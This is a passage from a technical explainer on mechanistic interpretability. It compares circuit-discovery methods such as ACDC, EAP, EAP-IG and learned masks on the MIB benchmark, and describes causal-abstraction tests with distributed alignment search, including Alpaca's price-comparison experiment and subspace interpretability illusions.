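The order in which ACDC tests connections can affect which circuit it finds. Suppose two connections carry the same information and either is enough, as in the OR gate of the previous section. ACDC removes whichever it tests first, because removing it changes nothing, and keeps the second, which is now essential. The threshold also doesn't guarantee a good circuit, because it limits only the extra damage from each removal, and thousands of small losses can add up.

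ACDC's results also depend on the values it substitutes for activations. On two small models compiled from known algorithms, it did badly when it replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

### Estimating every effect at once

ACDC has to run the model at least once for every connection. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) presents edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all connections from two runs of the model and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training.

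Let e be the value that a connection carries, and let M(e) be the metric, such as the logit difference, when everything else is as on the clean prompt. For a small change in e, a straight line approximates M well:

M(e_corrupted) ≈ M(e_clean) + (e_corrupted − e_clean) · gradient of M at e_clean.

The estimated effect of corrupting the connection is therefore the change in its value times the gradient. Both are vectors, so we multiply them entry by entry and add the results. If corruption changes the value from (3, 1) to (1, 2) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the estimate is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = −1.2, so the metric should fall by 1.2. The values come from the two runs and the gradients from the backward pass. All connections into the same input share one gradient, because the component adds their values together.

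EAP recovered hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, but its estimates of each connection's effect were not very accurate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they accounted for only 27% of the variance in the effects Syed and colleagues measured by patching the connections.

The approximation fails most clearly when the metric has saturated, meaning that it no longer responds to small changes. For example, suppose M(z) = min(z, 1), where z is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting z lowers M from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But M is flat above z = 1, so the gradient at z = 3 is zero, and so is the EAP score.

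Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along the path between the two values. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the third of the path where z is below 1 and 0 on the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying by the change of −3 gives −1, the true effect. With only five equally spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3), one of the five gradients is nonzero, so the estimate is −0.6, which is still closer to the true effect than zero.

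Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied this idea to connections and called the method EAP-IG. They blend the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts in *m* steps and average the gradients:

score = (change in the connection's value) × (1/m) × (sum of the gradients at the *m* blended inputs).

They found that five steps were enough. The score is still an approximation, because blending the prompts changes every component at once, while patching changes a single connection. But blending makes KL divergence usable as the metric. On the clean prompt the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and plain EAP scores every connection zero.

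On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was large for subject-verb agreement, where EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 connections. This was partly because EAP scored the connection from the input to the first MLP too low. On IOI, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the full model's performance, while circuits chosen using exact patching scores passed 80%.

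### Training a mask

Another approach gives each connection a mask, a number between 0 and 1, and trains all the masks together while the model's weights stay fixed. *Subnetwork Probing* was an early example, and *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) applied the idea to connections. If z is a connection's mask, the connection passes on

z × (clean value) + (1 − z) × (corrupted value).

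A mask of 1 keeps the connection and a mask of 0 removes it. Gradient descent can't adjust a yes-or-no choice directly, so the masks take values in between during training. The training loss combines the difference from the full model's output with a penalty on the number of connections kept. After training, the researcher rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

The masks change together, so this method can account for interactions that separate scores miss. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that learned masks over individual activations gave much smaller circuits than gradient scores did, at every level of task performance tested. But if two connections are interchangeable, the penalty favours dropping one of them, and the random starting values may determine which.

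### Comparing the methods

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested these methods on different tasks with different measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, provides common tests. Its circuit track uses IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and ARC, which consists of school science questions split into an easy and a hard set. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every model can do every task, so the track covers eleven combinations of model and task.

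Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. With m for the logit difference, a circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(circuit) − m(all corrupted)) / (m(full model) − m(all corrupted)).

An f of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and an f of 0 means it does no better than a fully corrupted one. Mueller and colleagues plot f against circuit size, then compute the area under the curve (CPR, where higher is better) and the area between the curve and the line f = 1 (CMD, where lower is better). A method whose circuits all had f = 1.2 would have a CPR of 1.2 and a CMD of 0.2. Leaving out components that work against the right answer can raise f above 1, which can improve CPR while making CMD worse.

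Small circuits contribute little to either area, because circuits with under 10% of the connections occupy only a tenth of the size axis. A method that recovered nothing with 2% of the connections and matched the model perfectly from 5% upwards would have a CMD of only 0.035.

| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 small | CMD: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: mean of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
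| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too slow for larger models |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | too much memory for larger models |

EAP-IG does best on average. Its lead over EAP is tiny on CMD but much larger on CPR, where EAP-IG averages 1.56 and EAP averages 0.93. Surprisingly, EAP-IG often beats exact patching, which it approximates. Exact patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may partly explain its worse results. It also tests each connection alone, and interactions like those in the IOI circuit can make the resulting scores poor predictors of what happens when thousands of connections change together.

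Mueller and colleagues did not include ACDC in this comparison. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared ACDC with EAP-IG on a copying task in the Pythia family of language models, using circuits of equal size. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 3% to 12% of the connections on average and gave the right next word on 88% to 96% of prompts, compared with 2% to 15% of prompts for EAP-IG's circuits. The task and measure differ from MIB's, but the result suggests that a method can score well on a benchmark and still perform poorly at the circuit sizes researchers most want to study.

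Later entries brought modest gains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight circuit methods submitted by three teams. One team averaged three kinds of attribution score with a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43, while CMD stayed at 0.03. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the training data. Its method matched or beat EAP-IG's CMD on most of the combinations of task and model it entered, but did far worse on multiple choice in Llama (0.45 against 0.14).

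In 2026, Arora and colleagues tested RelP, which computes gradients through a simplified replacement for the model. On Llama, RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared its method with Matryoshka Attribution, another recent method, which had a higher CPR. Most of that lead on MIB came from circuits that favoured the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. Such circuits may help improve performance, but they explain the model less accurately.

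### Many circuits for one behaviour

A high score shows that a circuit can reproduce the behaviour, but a quite different circuit might do so just as well. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such alternatives, mostly in GPT-2 small. They required each circuit to work with every other connection set to zero, which is stricter than giving those connections corrupted values. They call a circuit that passes this test a sheaf.

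Their method trains masks with a loss that rewards correct answers and small circuits, and also requires the rest of the network to fail once the circuit is gone. After finding one circuit, R, they run the search again with an extra penalty:

overlap penalty = (sum of the new mask probabilities over the connections in R) / (total number of connections).

The penalty makes the new circuit less likely to include connections already in R. On IOI it led to two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each ranked the correct name above the repeated one on every test prompt, yet they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in either. This overlap is small but roughly double the 46 or so connections that two random sets of these sizes would share, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Across nine tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 4% to 11% and had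 accuracies between 91% and 100%.

The circuits found by other methods varied even without the penalty. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC tested the heads in each layer, the resulting IOI circuits shared 174 of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one of them. EAP's circuits changed when the prompts used different names.

The circuits also vary more when they have to reproduce less of the model's behaviour. When Edge Pruning was trained to match the whole output distribution on IOI, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34%. When training rewarded only the right choice of name, the figure fell to 6.4%. The accuracy test used for the main results is similarly loose, since a circuit can always rank the correct name above the wrong one, but by a very different margin from the full model's.

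The two IOI circuits also cannot fully replace each other. Removing the first from the network cut accuracy to 46%, slightly below chance, even though 93% of the second circuit remained. Either the 96 connections they share are crucial, or the rest of the network disrupts what is left of the second circuit.

There is some evidence that the circuits share a common core. Across 20 searches with the overlap penalty, the circuits averaged 929 connections and had 11 in common. By chance they would have had none in common, and those 11 alone reached over 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues cut the 11 down to three that still reached 86.7%: from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. When they removed these three from the IOI circuits already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they instead banned all three from a new search, they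 found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. They could find good circuits without the three only by treating prompts with "Mary" first and prompts with "John" first as separate tasks. They conclude that no connection is indispensable, but their results suggest that the three together are close to indispensable for IOI as a whole.

The tiny circuit also shows how a subgraph can solve a task differently from the full model. L10H7, the negative name mover, lowers the score of names it attends to. The circuit keeps only the head's value input, so its queries and keys don't vary with position and it should attend to every position equally. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower John's score more. That would be enough to choose the right name without the S-inhibition heads or any of the three name movers.

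Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If the contributions of connections roughly add up, a large network has so many subsets of connections that different subsets will produce nearly the same total. Small differences in that total don't matter as long as the correct answer still scores highest. The argument assumes that the network is approximately linear around the inputs being studied, but the interactions in the IOI circuit show that this can be a poor approximation.

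### Different circuits, same computation

Makou and colleagues draw a different conclusion from similar variation. They gave Pythia models a sequence of random words, repeated the first five, and tested whether the model would predict the sixth. The rule was the same in all five conditions, but the words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture weighted by frequency. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five models, sampling new words each time, and obtained 75 circuits.

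Circuits from the same band differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different bands overlapped by 36.6% on average, and circuits from the same band by 38.5%. To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added extra connections from one band's circuit. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band that supplied the connections. Connections found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest, which was poor at the task.

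The test can detect real differences. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised table after another. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and using the table relied on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, while circuits from repeated searches on the same rule overlapped by 79%. Adding connections from one rule's circuit gave no benefit on the other rule.

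But transfer shows only that a circuit isn't specialised for one band, since two different mechanisms that both worked on all words would transfer just as well. Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands, and the output nearly always followed the swapped-in stream. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the swaps worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer. The better evidence that the circuits share a mechanism is that their common core contains 85% to 100% of the known copying mechanism, in which induction heads use information from previous-token heads.

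Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for the variation. The search may be unstable, one mechanism may have several sufficient subsets of connections, or the model may contain several independent routes to the answer. Their results support the first two but neither establish nor rule out the third. Chen and colleagues' circuits may similarly be separate mechanisms or different samples of one widely distributed computation, and comparing lists of connections can't show which.

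For practical work, Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches per behaviour and keeping the connections that most of them select. They also warn against the common practice of keeping every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. In the largest Pythia model, that practice raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points, because it restored thousands of connections that the search had removed.

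## Price comparison in Alpaca: testing a hypothesised algorithm

Comparing connections can't settle whether two circuits carry out the same computation. Another approach is to first write down an algorithm the network might be running, including its intermediate variables, and then search the activations for something that behaves like each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to find out how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, decides whether a price lies between two bounds.

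### Swapping one number in a sum

A post by the Stanford AI Lab introduces the method with a small network that adds three numbers perfectly. One hypothesis is that the network first computes S1, the sum of the first two numbers, and then adds the third. On [1, 3, 5] this algorithm computes S1 = 4 and outputs 9. On [4, 5, 6] it computes S1 = 9 and outputs 15. If we run the algorithm on [1, 3, 5] but set S1 to 9, its value on [4, 5, 6], the output is 9 + 5 = 14.

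The researcher then does the same to the network. She picks an activation that she guesses plays the role of S1, stores its value when the network runs on [4, 5, 6], and inserts that value while the network runs on [1, 3, 5]. If the network outputs 14, it has passed one test. This procedure, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching with the output predicted in advance. The input being processed, here [1, 3, 5], is the base, and the input that supplies the value, here [4, 5, 6], is the source.

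Other hypotheses predict different outputs. If the activation carries the sum of the second and third numbers, the output will be 1 + 11 = 12. If it carries the finished answer, the output will be 15, and if it carries nothing relevant, the output will stay at 9. The source must be chosen so that these predictions differ. With [4, 5, 5] as the source, the output would be 14 whether the activation carries S1 or the finished answer.

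Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. It depends on an alignment map, which says which part of the activations stands for which variable and how to translate their values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that map if, for every input and every intervention on the aligned parts,

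translation of (network's output after the intervention) = algorithm's output after the translated intervention.

Trained networks rarely meet this standard exactly, so researchers use IIA to measure how close they come. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still have a low IIA because it uses a different algorithm from the hypothesised one.

### Rotating the activations before the swap

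The simplest alignment map gives each variable its own group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can fail with only two neurons. Its example network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output yes only if both are 1. The first layer rotates the input vector by 20 degrees, so the two neurons have the values (−0.34, 0.94) on input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) on input (1, 1). The network then adds the two values, subtracts 1.8, and outputs yes if the result is positive. It classifies all four possible inputs correctly.

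Suppose the algorithm keeps each input in its own variable and combines them at the end. With (0, 1) as the base and the first variable taken from (1, 1), the algorithm has two 1s and answers yes. Swapping the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), and 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers no and the hypothesis seems to be wrong.

We now turn both activation vectors back by 20 degrees before the swap. The base becomes (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), and undoing the turn gives (0.60, 1.28). The network's result is now 0.08, so it answers yes, as predicted. The network does keep the two variables separate, along directions turned 20 degrees from the axes of its neurons.

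Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the turn from data. Let h(base) and h(source) be the activation vectors from the two runs. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which turns or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, and let m be a list with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for the rest. DAS replaces the base activation with

h(new) = Rᵀ [ (1 − m) ∘ R h(base) + m ∘ R h(source) ],

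where ∘ multiplies entry by entry and Rᵀ, the transpose of R, undoes the turn. The network runs on from h(new), and gradient descent adjusts R to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction. The network's own weights stay fixed. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates. The coordinates left over keep their base values, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as holding activity that is irrelevant to the hypothesised variables.

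### The hierarchical-equality experiment

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a puzzle that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. The researchers trained a three-layer network that solved the puzzle perfectly and compared three algorithms that also solve it. The first computes whether each pair matches and compares the results. The second has a variable only for whether the first pair matches, and the third has one only for the identity of the first object. Chance accuracy is about 0.50.

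| Variables in the algorithm | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Search over groups of neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| First equality only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

These DAS scores come from a network with 16 neurons per layer, and each of the algorithm's variables was assigned eight of the 16 rotated coordinates. The search over groups of neurons would have missed the structure that DAS found in the first layer. The scores are the best of three runs and come from the training data, so they may be somewhat too high.

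A perfect score doesn't show that the variable is labelled correctly. Geiger and colleagues tested the label by learning a second rotation inside the subspace they had found, to see whether that subspace contained simpler variables. In the equality network, searching the subspace for the first equality for the identity of the first object gave a score of about 0.51, so the network seems to represent the relation itself.

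The same check gave the opposite result in BERT, an older language model that had been fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the second rotation split this subspace into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. Swapping two words also swaps whatever relation holds between them, so the first test would give the same result whether the subspace stored the relation or the identities of the words.

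### Learning the size of the subspace

DAS leaves the researcher to decide how many coordinates to swap. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, a full search would need a separate training run for every size from 1 to 1,024. Wu and colleagues avoided this with Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. It replaces the 0s and 1s in m with values in between:

m(k) = σ((k − lower)/β) × σ((upper − k)/β).

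Here k is the number of the coordinate, "lower" and "upper" are the boundaries of the variable's block, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the block runs from 0 to 100. With β = 10, coordinates 90, 100 and 110 get weights of about 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, so the gradient shows whether moving the boundary would help. Training gradually lowers β. At β = 1, coordinate 90 has a weight of almost 1 and coordinate 110 almost 0, and for the final test the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1. Requiring a contiguous block isn't a limitation, because the rotation can place any directions inside it.

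### Four algorithms for checking a price

The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between, say, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca answered correctly on 85% of prompts. Wu and colleagues wrote down four algorithms, each of which would always give the right answer:

- The lower-bound algorithm stores whether the price is above the lower bound, then checks the upper bound at the end.
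- The two-bounds algorithm stores the results of both checks and answers yes if both are true.
- The midpoint algorithm stores the midpoint of the two bounds and answers yes if the price is no further from it than half the distance between them.
- The bracket algorithm stores the pair of bounds as a single interval and compares the price with it at the end.

These algorithms give the same answers to ordinary prompts, but swaps can tell them apart. Suppose the base has bounds of 3.00 and 8.00 and a price of 2.00, which is too low, and the source has bounds of 4.00 and 9.00 and a price of 9.50, which is too high. The correct answer to both is no. If we replace the base's variable for the lower-bound check with the source's, the first two algorithms predict yes, because the source's price is above its lower bound and the base's price is below its upper bound. The bracket algorithm predicts no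 after the swap, because 2.00 is outside the source's interval of 4.00 to 9.00. The midpoint algorithm also predicts no, because 2.00 is 4.50 away from the source's midpoint of 6.50 and the limit is 2.50.

Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS at seven of Alpaca's 32 layers and at every token position from the price to the end of the prompt. The table gives the highest IIA at any position, along with the approximate score for a random rotation.

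| Algorithm | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Two bounds | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two algorithms that check bounds did far better than the others. They are compatible, because a network that stores both checks also stores the first. Their scores slightly exceed Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85, which can happen when a swap moves the model into a state where it makes fewer mistakes. The results of the checks first became clear around layer 10, a token or two after the price, and seemed to reach the final token later.

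In successful runs, each variable took up 5% to 10% of the activation space, or roughly 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions. A single direction could encode a yes-or-no variable, so these subspaces may well contain other information.

### Controls and transfer

A rotation of this size has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so DAS might be able to find an alignment in almost any model. To test this, Wu and colleagues ran it on the first layer of a model with the same architecture but random weights. This model couldn't do the task, yet DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69, about the score from always giving the most common answer. It had found directions that push the output towards "yes" or "no", and it could find others that push it towards "dog" or "give". The midpoint and bracket algorithms scored barely higher than 0.69 on the trained model.

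The trained model differed from the random one in how well its alignments transferred to new prompts. The researchers trained a rotation on prompts with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, then tested it without further training on bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the first pair and 0.95 on the second. A subspace that recorded only whether the price was above 5.49 would have failed on the second pair, where nearly every price above 5.49 is too high. The two-bounds alignment also kept an IIA of 0.83 both when irrelevant text preceded the instruction and when the prompt asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". The random model's alignments scored zero on all these checks.

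Wu and colleagues also tested 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly, and the IIA for two bounds was still 0.71. They suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer. That is plausible, but they compare the 0.71 with an accuracy of zero, which makes the result look stronger than it is. With two possible answers, about half of the predictions would match by chance.

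### Features learned without the algorithm

DAS is guided by the algorithm's predictions, while sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their features from activations alone. A second track of MIB, the benchmark from the previous section, tests whether SAE features already line up with the variables that DAS finds. Mueller and colleagues compare DAS with methods that take a fixed set of axes and learn only which of them to swap. The axes are the activation vector's own coordinates, its principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), or SAE features. The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector.

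In a multiple-choice task, the hypothesised algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the base labels its choices A, B, C and D, and the source uses other letters and has its right answer in second place. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, while swapping in the source's answer should make it give the source's letter. Another task, from the RAVEL benchmark, involves the country, continent and language of cities. Swapping the continent should change answers about continents but not those about countries or languages. In the addition task, the variable is the carried 1. If the model adds 17 and 25 but takes the carry from 30 + 47, it should answer 32 instead of 42.

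The results for Llama-3.1 8B are IIA percentages. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is the IIA at the best layer.

| Method | Position of the right choice | Continent of a city | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Own coordinates | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| SAE features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
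| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS has an unfair advantage because only DAS uses the hypothesised algorithm to build its axes. Mueller and colleagues treat its score as a ceiling for the other methods. Comparing SAE features with plain coordinates is fairer, and the SAE features did worse. They may still help discover variables that nobody has hypothesised, but this track doesn't test that.

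A better unsupervised method may close the gap. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) presents MFA, which also learns its features without the hypothesised algorithm. On multiple choice and RAVEL, MFA consistently beat the other unsupervised methods and often came close to the supervised ones.

In tests for a variable representing the carried 1, every method scored at chance on Gemma-2 2B, and there were only faint signs of success on Llama. Perhaps these models don't carry when they add, or they store the carry in a form that no rotation can isolate. Arad and colleagues report that non-linear methods substantially improved results on this track in 2025, though more flexible maps make a false match easier to find.

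MIB also examined the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had shown that these heads carry both the position and the identity of the repeated name but hadn't separated the two. When Mueller and colleagues matched whole heads to variables, the best split assigned position to L7H3, L7H9 and L8H6, and the name to L8H10. Using subspaces that DAS found within the heads lowered the mean squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name. The typical error is still almost 1.5 logits, so the separation is far from clean.

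### Automating the search for a location

With DAS, someone still has to try each layer and token position. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, gave part of this job to a second transformer. The researcher describes a concept in words, such as "the country of a city". The second transformer processes this description together with the target model's activations on the base and source prompts. It then chooses which source tokens to copy from and which base tokens to change, and computes a vector v that determines the subspace. It does this by reflecting a fixed starting subspace with the matrix

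H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv),

where I is the identity matrix. A reflection keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular, so the result is always a valid subspace for a DAS swap. The researcher still chooses the layer.

On RAVEL, HyperDAS averaged 84.7, compared with 76.0 for a version of DAS that always swaps at the last token of the name. The score is the average of two percentages: how often a swap changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves other attributes alone. HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation.

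A search tool this powerful can get a good score without finding the concept. HyperDAS could, for example, check which attribute the base prompt asks about and intervene only when it matches the requested concept, so Sun and colleagues hid that part of the prompt. Even then, in names of three tokens, the best version usually read the attribute from the last token and wrote it to the second-to-last. If a variable has a location, reading and writing should use the same one. When Sun and colleagues encouraged HyperDAS to treat the two prompts alike, its average fell to 76.9, hardly better than the older method. Most of that drop came from prompts about verbs, and on cities the symmetric version did slightly better. In late layers, HyperDAS often wrote to punctuation in prompts formatted as computer data, where nobody had expected the model to store facts about cities. The model may store those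 facts there, or HyperDAS may have found another way to score well without finding the concept.

### Where an algorithm holds and where it fails

An IIA of 0.78 could mean that the algorithm is slightly wrong for all inputs, or right for some and wrong for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by testing inputs in pairs. They link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted outputs, then look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

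They first fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute (A and B) or C, where A, B and C are simple comparisons between tokens. They began with a deliberately crude hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. At one position in layer 7, DAS found an alignment for this variable with an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "A and B" was true. When it is false, the answer equals C, so swaps within that group give the predicted answer even if the site carries only C. When it is true, the answer is true whatever C is, so swaps within that group don't change the output. The failures come from swaps between the groups. If the site carried exactly C, and A, B and C were independent and each true half the time, the IIA would be about 0.81, close to the measured value.

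From the groups, the researchers identified "A and B" as a possible missing variable. They repeated the procedure on that variable and found the separate variables A and B, which gave them the whole algorithm. The result also ruled out a different algorithm, "(A or C) and (B or C)", which gives the same answer on every input.

In a second task, Gemma-2 2B had to recall who did what from a list of ten statements. The hypothesis that it stores the position of the relevant statement held for the first three statements and the last, but failed for the six in between. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by inspecting each position, whereas here it emerged from the links.

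High scores within a group can be misleading. On RAVEL, Li and colleagues used a subspace that DAS had learned for a city's language. Its overall IIA on new inputs was only 14.3%, but it reached about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so a subspace with no effect would also score highly. Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general.

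The method helps a researcher repair a hypothesis, but she still has to supply the task and a first guess. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their tests mostly involved one variable at a time.

### Searching without labels

Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Latent Assembly*, went further and withheld the names of the variables from the search. In their main task, a language model receives a table of people and must report one of four fields, such as job or city, for either the first or the last person. The search received one activation pattern for each of the eight combinations, in random order and without labels.

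It then tried all 840 ways of arranging the eight patterns in a grid of two rows and four columns. For each arrangement, it fitted

pattern(i, j) ≈ overall average + row effect(i) + column effect(j)

and measured how much variation was left over. In the right arrangement, changing the field should shift the activations by about the same amount whichever person the prompt selects. In the language model Qwen, the best arrangement left 3.5% unexplained and the next best 16.5%. When the researchers revealed the labels, the rows matched the two people and the columns matched the four fields.

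They then ran an interchange intervention, taking an activation from a prompt that asks for Alice's job and putting it into a second prompt that asks for Bob's city. Qwen and Gemma answered with Alice's city from the second prompt's table every time, and Llama did so 83% of the time. The activation therefore encodes which person to look up, since copying the answer would have produced a job.

So the search no longer needs a named variable, which is progress, but it still depends heavily on the researcher. Chen, Zhang and Feng built a task with two factors, set the search to look for a two-by-four grid, and chose the layers and tokens it collected activations from. In effect, they replaced one hypothesised algorithm with a family of 840 arrangements, all two-by-four grids. If the model had also used a third variable, or had divided the work in a way that doesn't fit a grid, this search could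 not have found it.

### The variables come before the test

Someone can accept all these results and still object that the most important decision came before any causal test. Wu and colleagues decided that "the price is above the lower bound" was worth looking for, and the theory of causal models could not help them make that choice, because it only covers how to reason about variables a researcher already has. A researcher who starts from the known computation graph can at least point to an attention head before having any idea what it does.

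The best defence of choosing the variables by hand is that swaps can prove a choice wrong. The midpoint algorithm is natural and always gives the right answer, so ordinary testing could not have counted against it, but the swaps did. Methods that learn variables without labels also rely on assumptions, such as sparsity or a grid of additive effects, so choosing by hand is less of a concession than it may seem.

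But a test against rivals can only reject the rivals that someone has written down. If Alpaca compared only whole dollars, it would treat 4.20 as reaching a lower bound of 4.60. For prices spread evenly between 0.00 and 9.99, this whole-dollar variable would differ from the real comparison only when the price and the bound have the same dollar figure and the price has fewer cents, which is about 5% of prompts. The predictions for swaps would differ in at most about 5% of cases. Alpaca gets 15% of prompts wrong, so an IIA of 0.90 is compatible with either variable. The original scores give no reason to try the whole-dollar algorithm, but once someone has thought of it, it's easy to test with prompts in which the price and the bound differ only in cents.

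Wu and colleagues say that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure in the model, though perhaps not the only one. A low score is harder to interpret, because the variable may be absent, or the network may store it in a non-linear form that the search missed.

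## When the search finds a variable the network may not use

A high IIA can also be misleading. DAS looks for any direction that produces the algorithm's predicted output when its value is swapped. The objective doesn't require that direction to affect the output when the network runs without intervention.

### A swap that works through a silent unit

Take a small network that copies a number. On input x, its three hidden units have the values (x, x, 0), and its output is

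y = h₁ + 2h₃.

The first unit carries the input to the output. The second has no effect on the output. The third would affect the output strongly, but it is zero on every input.

Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so the activations are (1, 1, 0) and (5, 5, 0). Swapping only the second unit gives (1, 5, 0), and the output stays at 1. Swapping only the third changes nothing, because it is zero in both runs. Now suppose DAS proposes the direction v = (0, 1, 1)/√2, an equal mix of these two units. The activations differ by 4/√2 along v, so the swap gives

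(1, 1, 0) + (4/√2) × (0, 1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1, 0) + (0, 2, 2) = (1, 3, 2).

The output is now 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, which is the source's value. This happens for every pair of inputs, so the hypothesis that v carries the input has an IIA of 100%.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) presents this example with the units in a different order and calls the result an interpretability illusion. The direction v passes the test by combining properties of two different units. The second unit differs between inputs, so the swap has something to transfer, and the third can change the output. Makelov and colleagues call the second unit's direction causally disconnected and the third's dormant. Swapping along a direction at angle α from the second unit's axis would raise the output by 4 sin 2α. This is largest at 45 degrees, so a search that maximises the effect of the swap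 will find the equal mix of the two units.

Swapping the second and third units together gives (1, 5, 0), and the output stays at 1. This swap also changes the activations along the perpendicular direction (0, 1, −1)/√2, which lowers the output by 4 and cancels the effect of swapping along v. A direction inside a group of units can therefore have a large effect when swapped alone, even though swapping the whole group has none.

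### The same pattern in GPT-2

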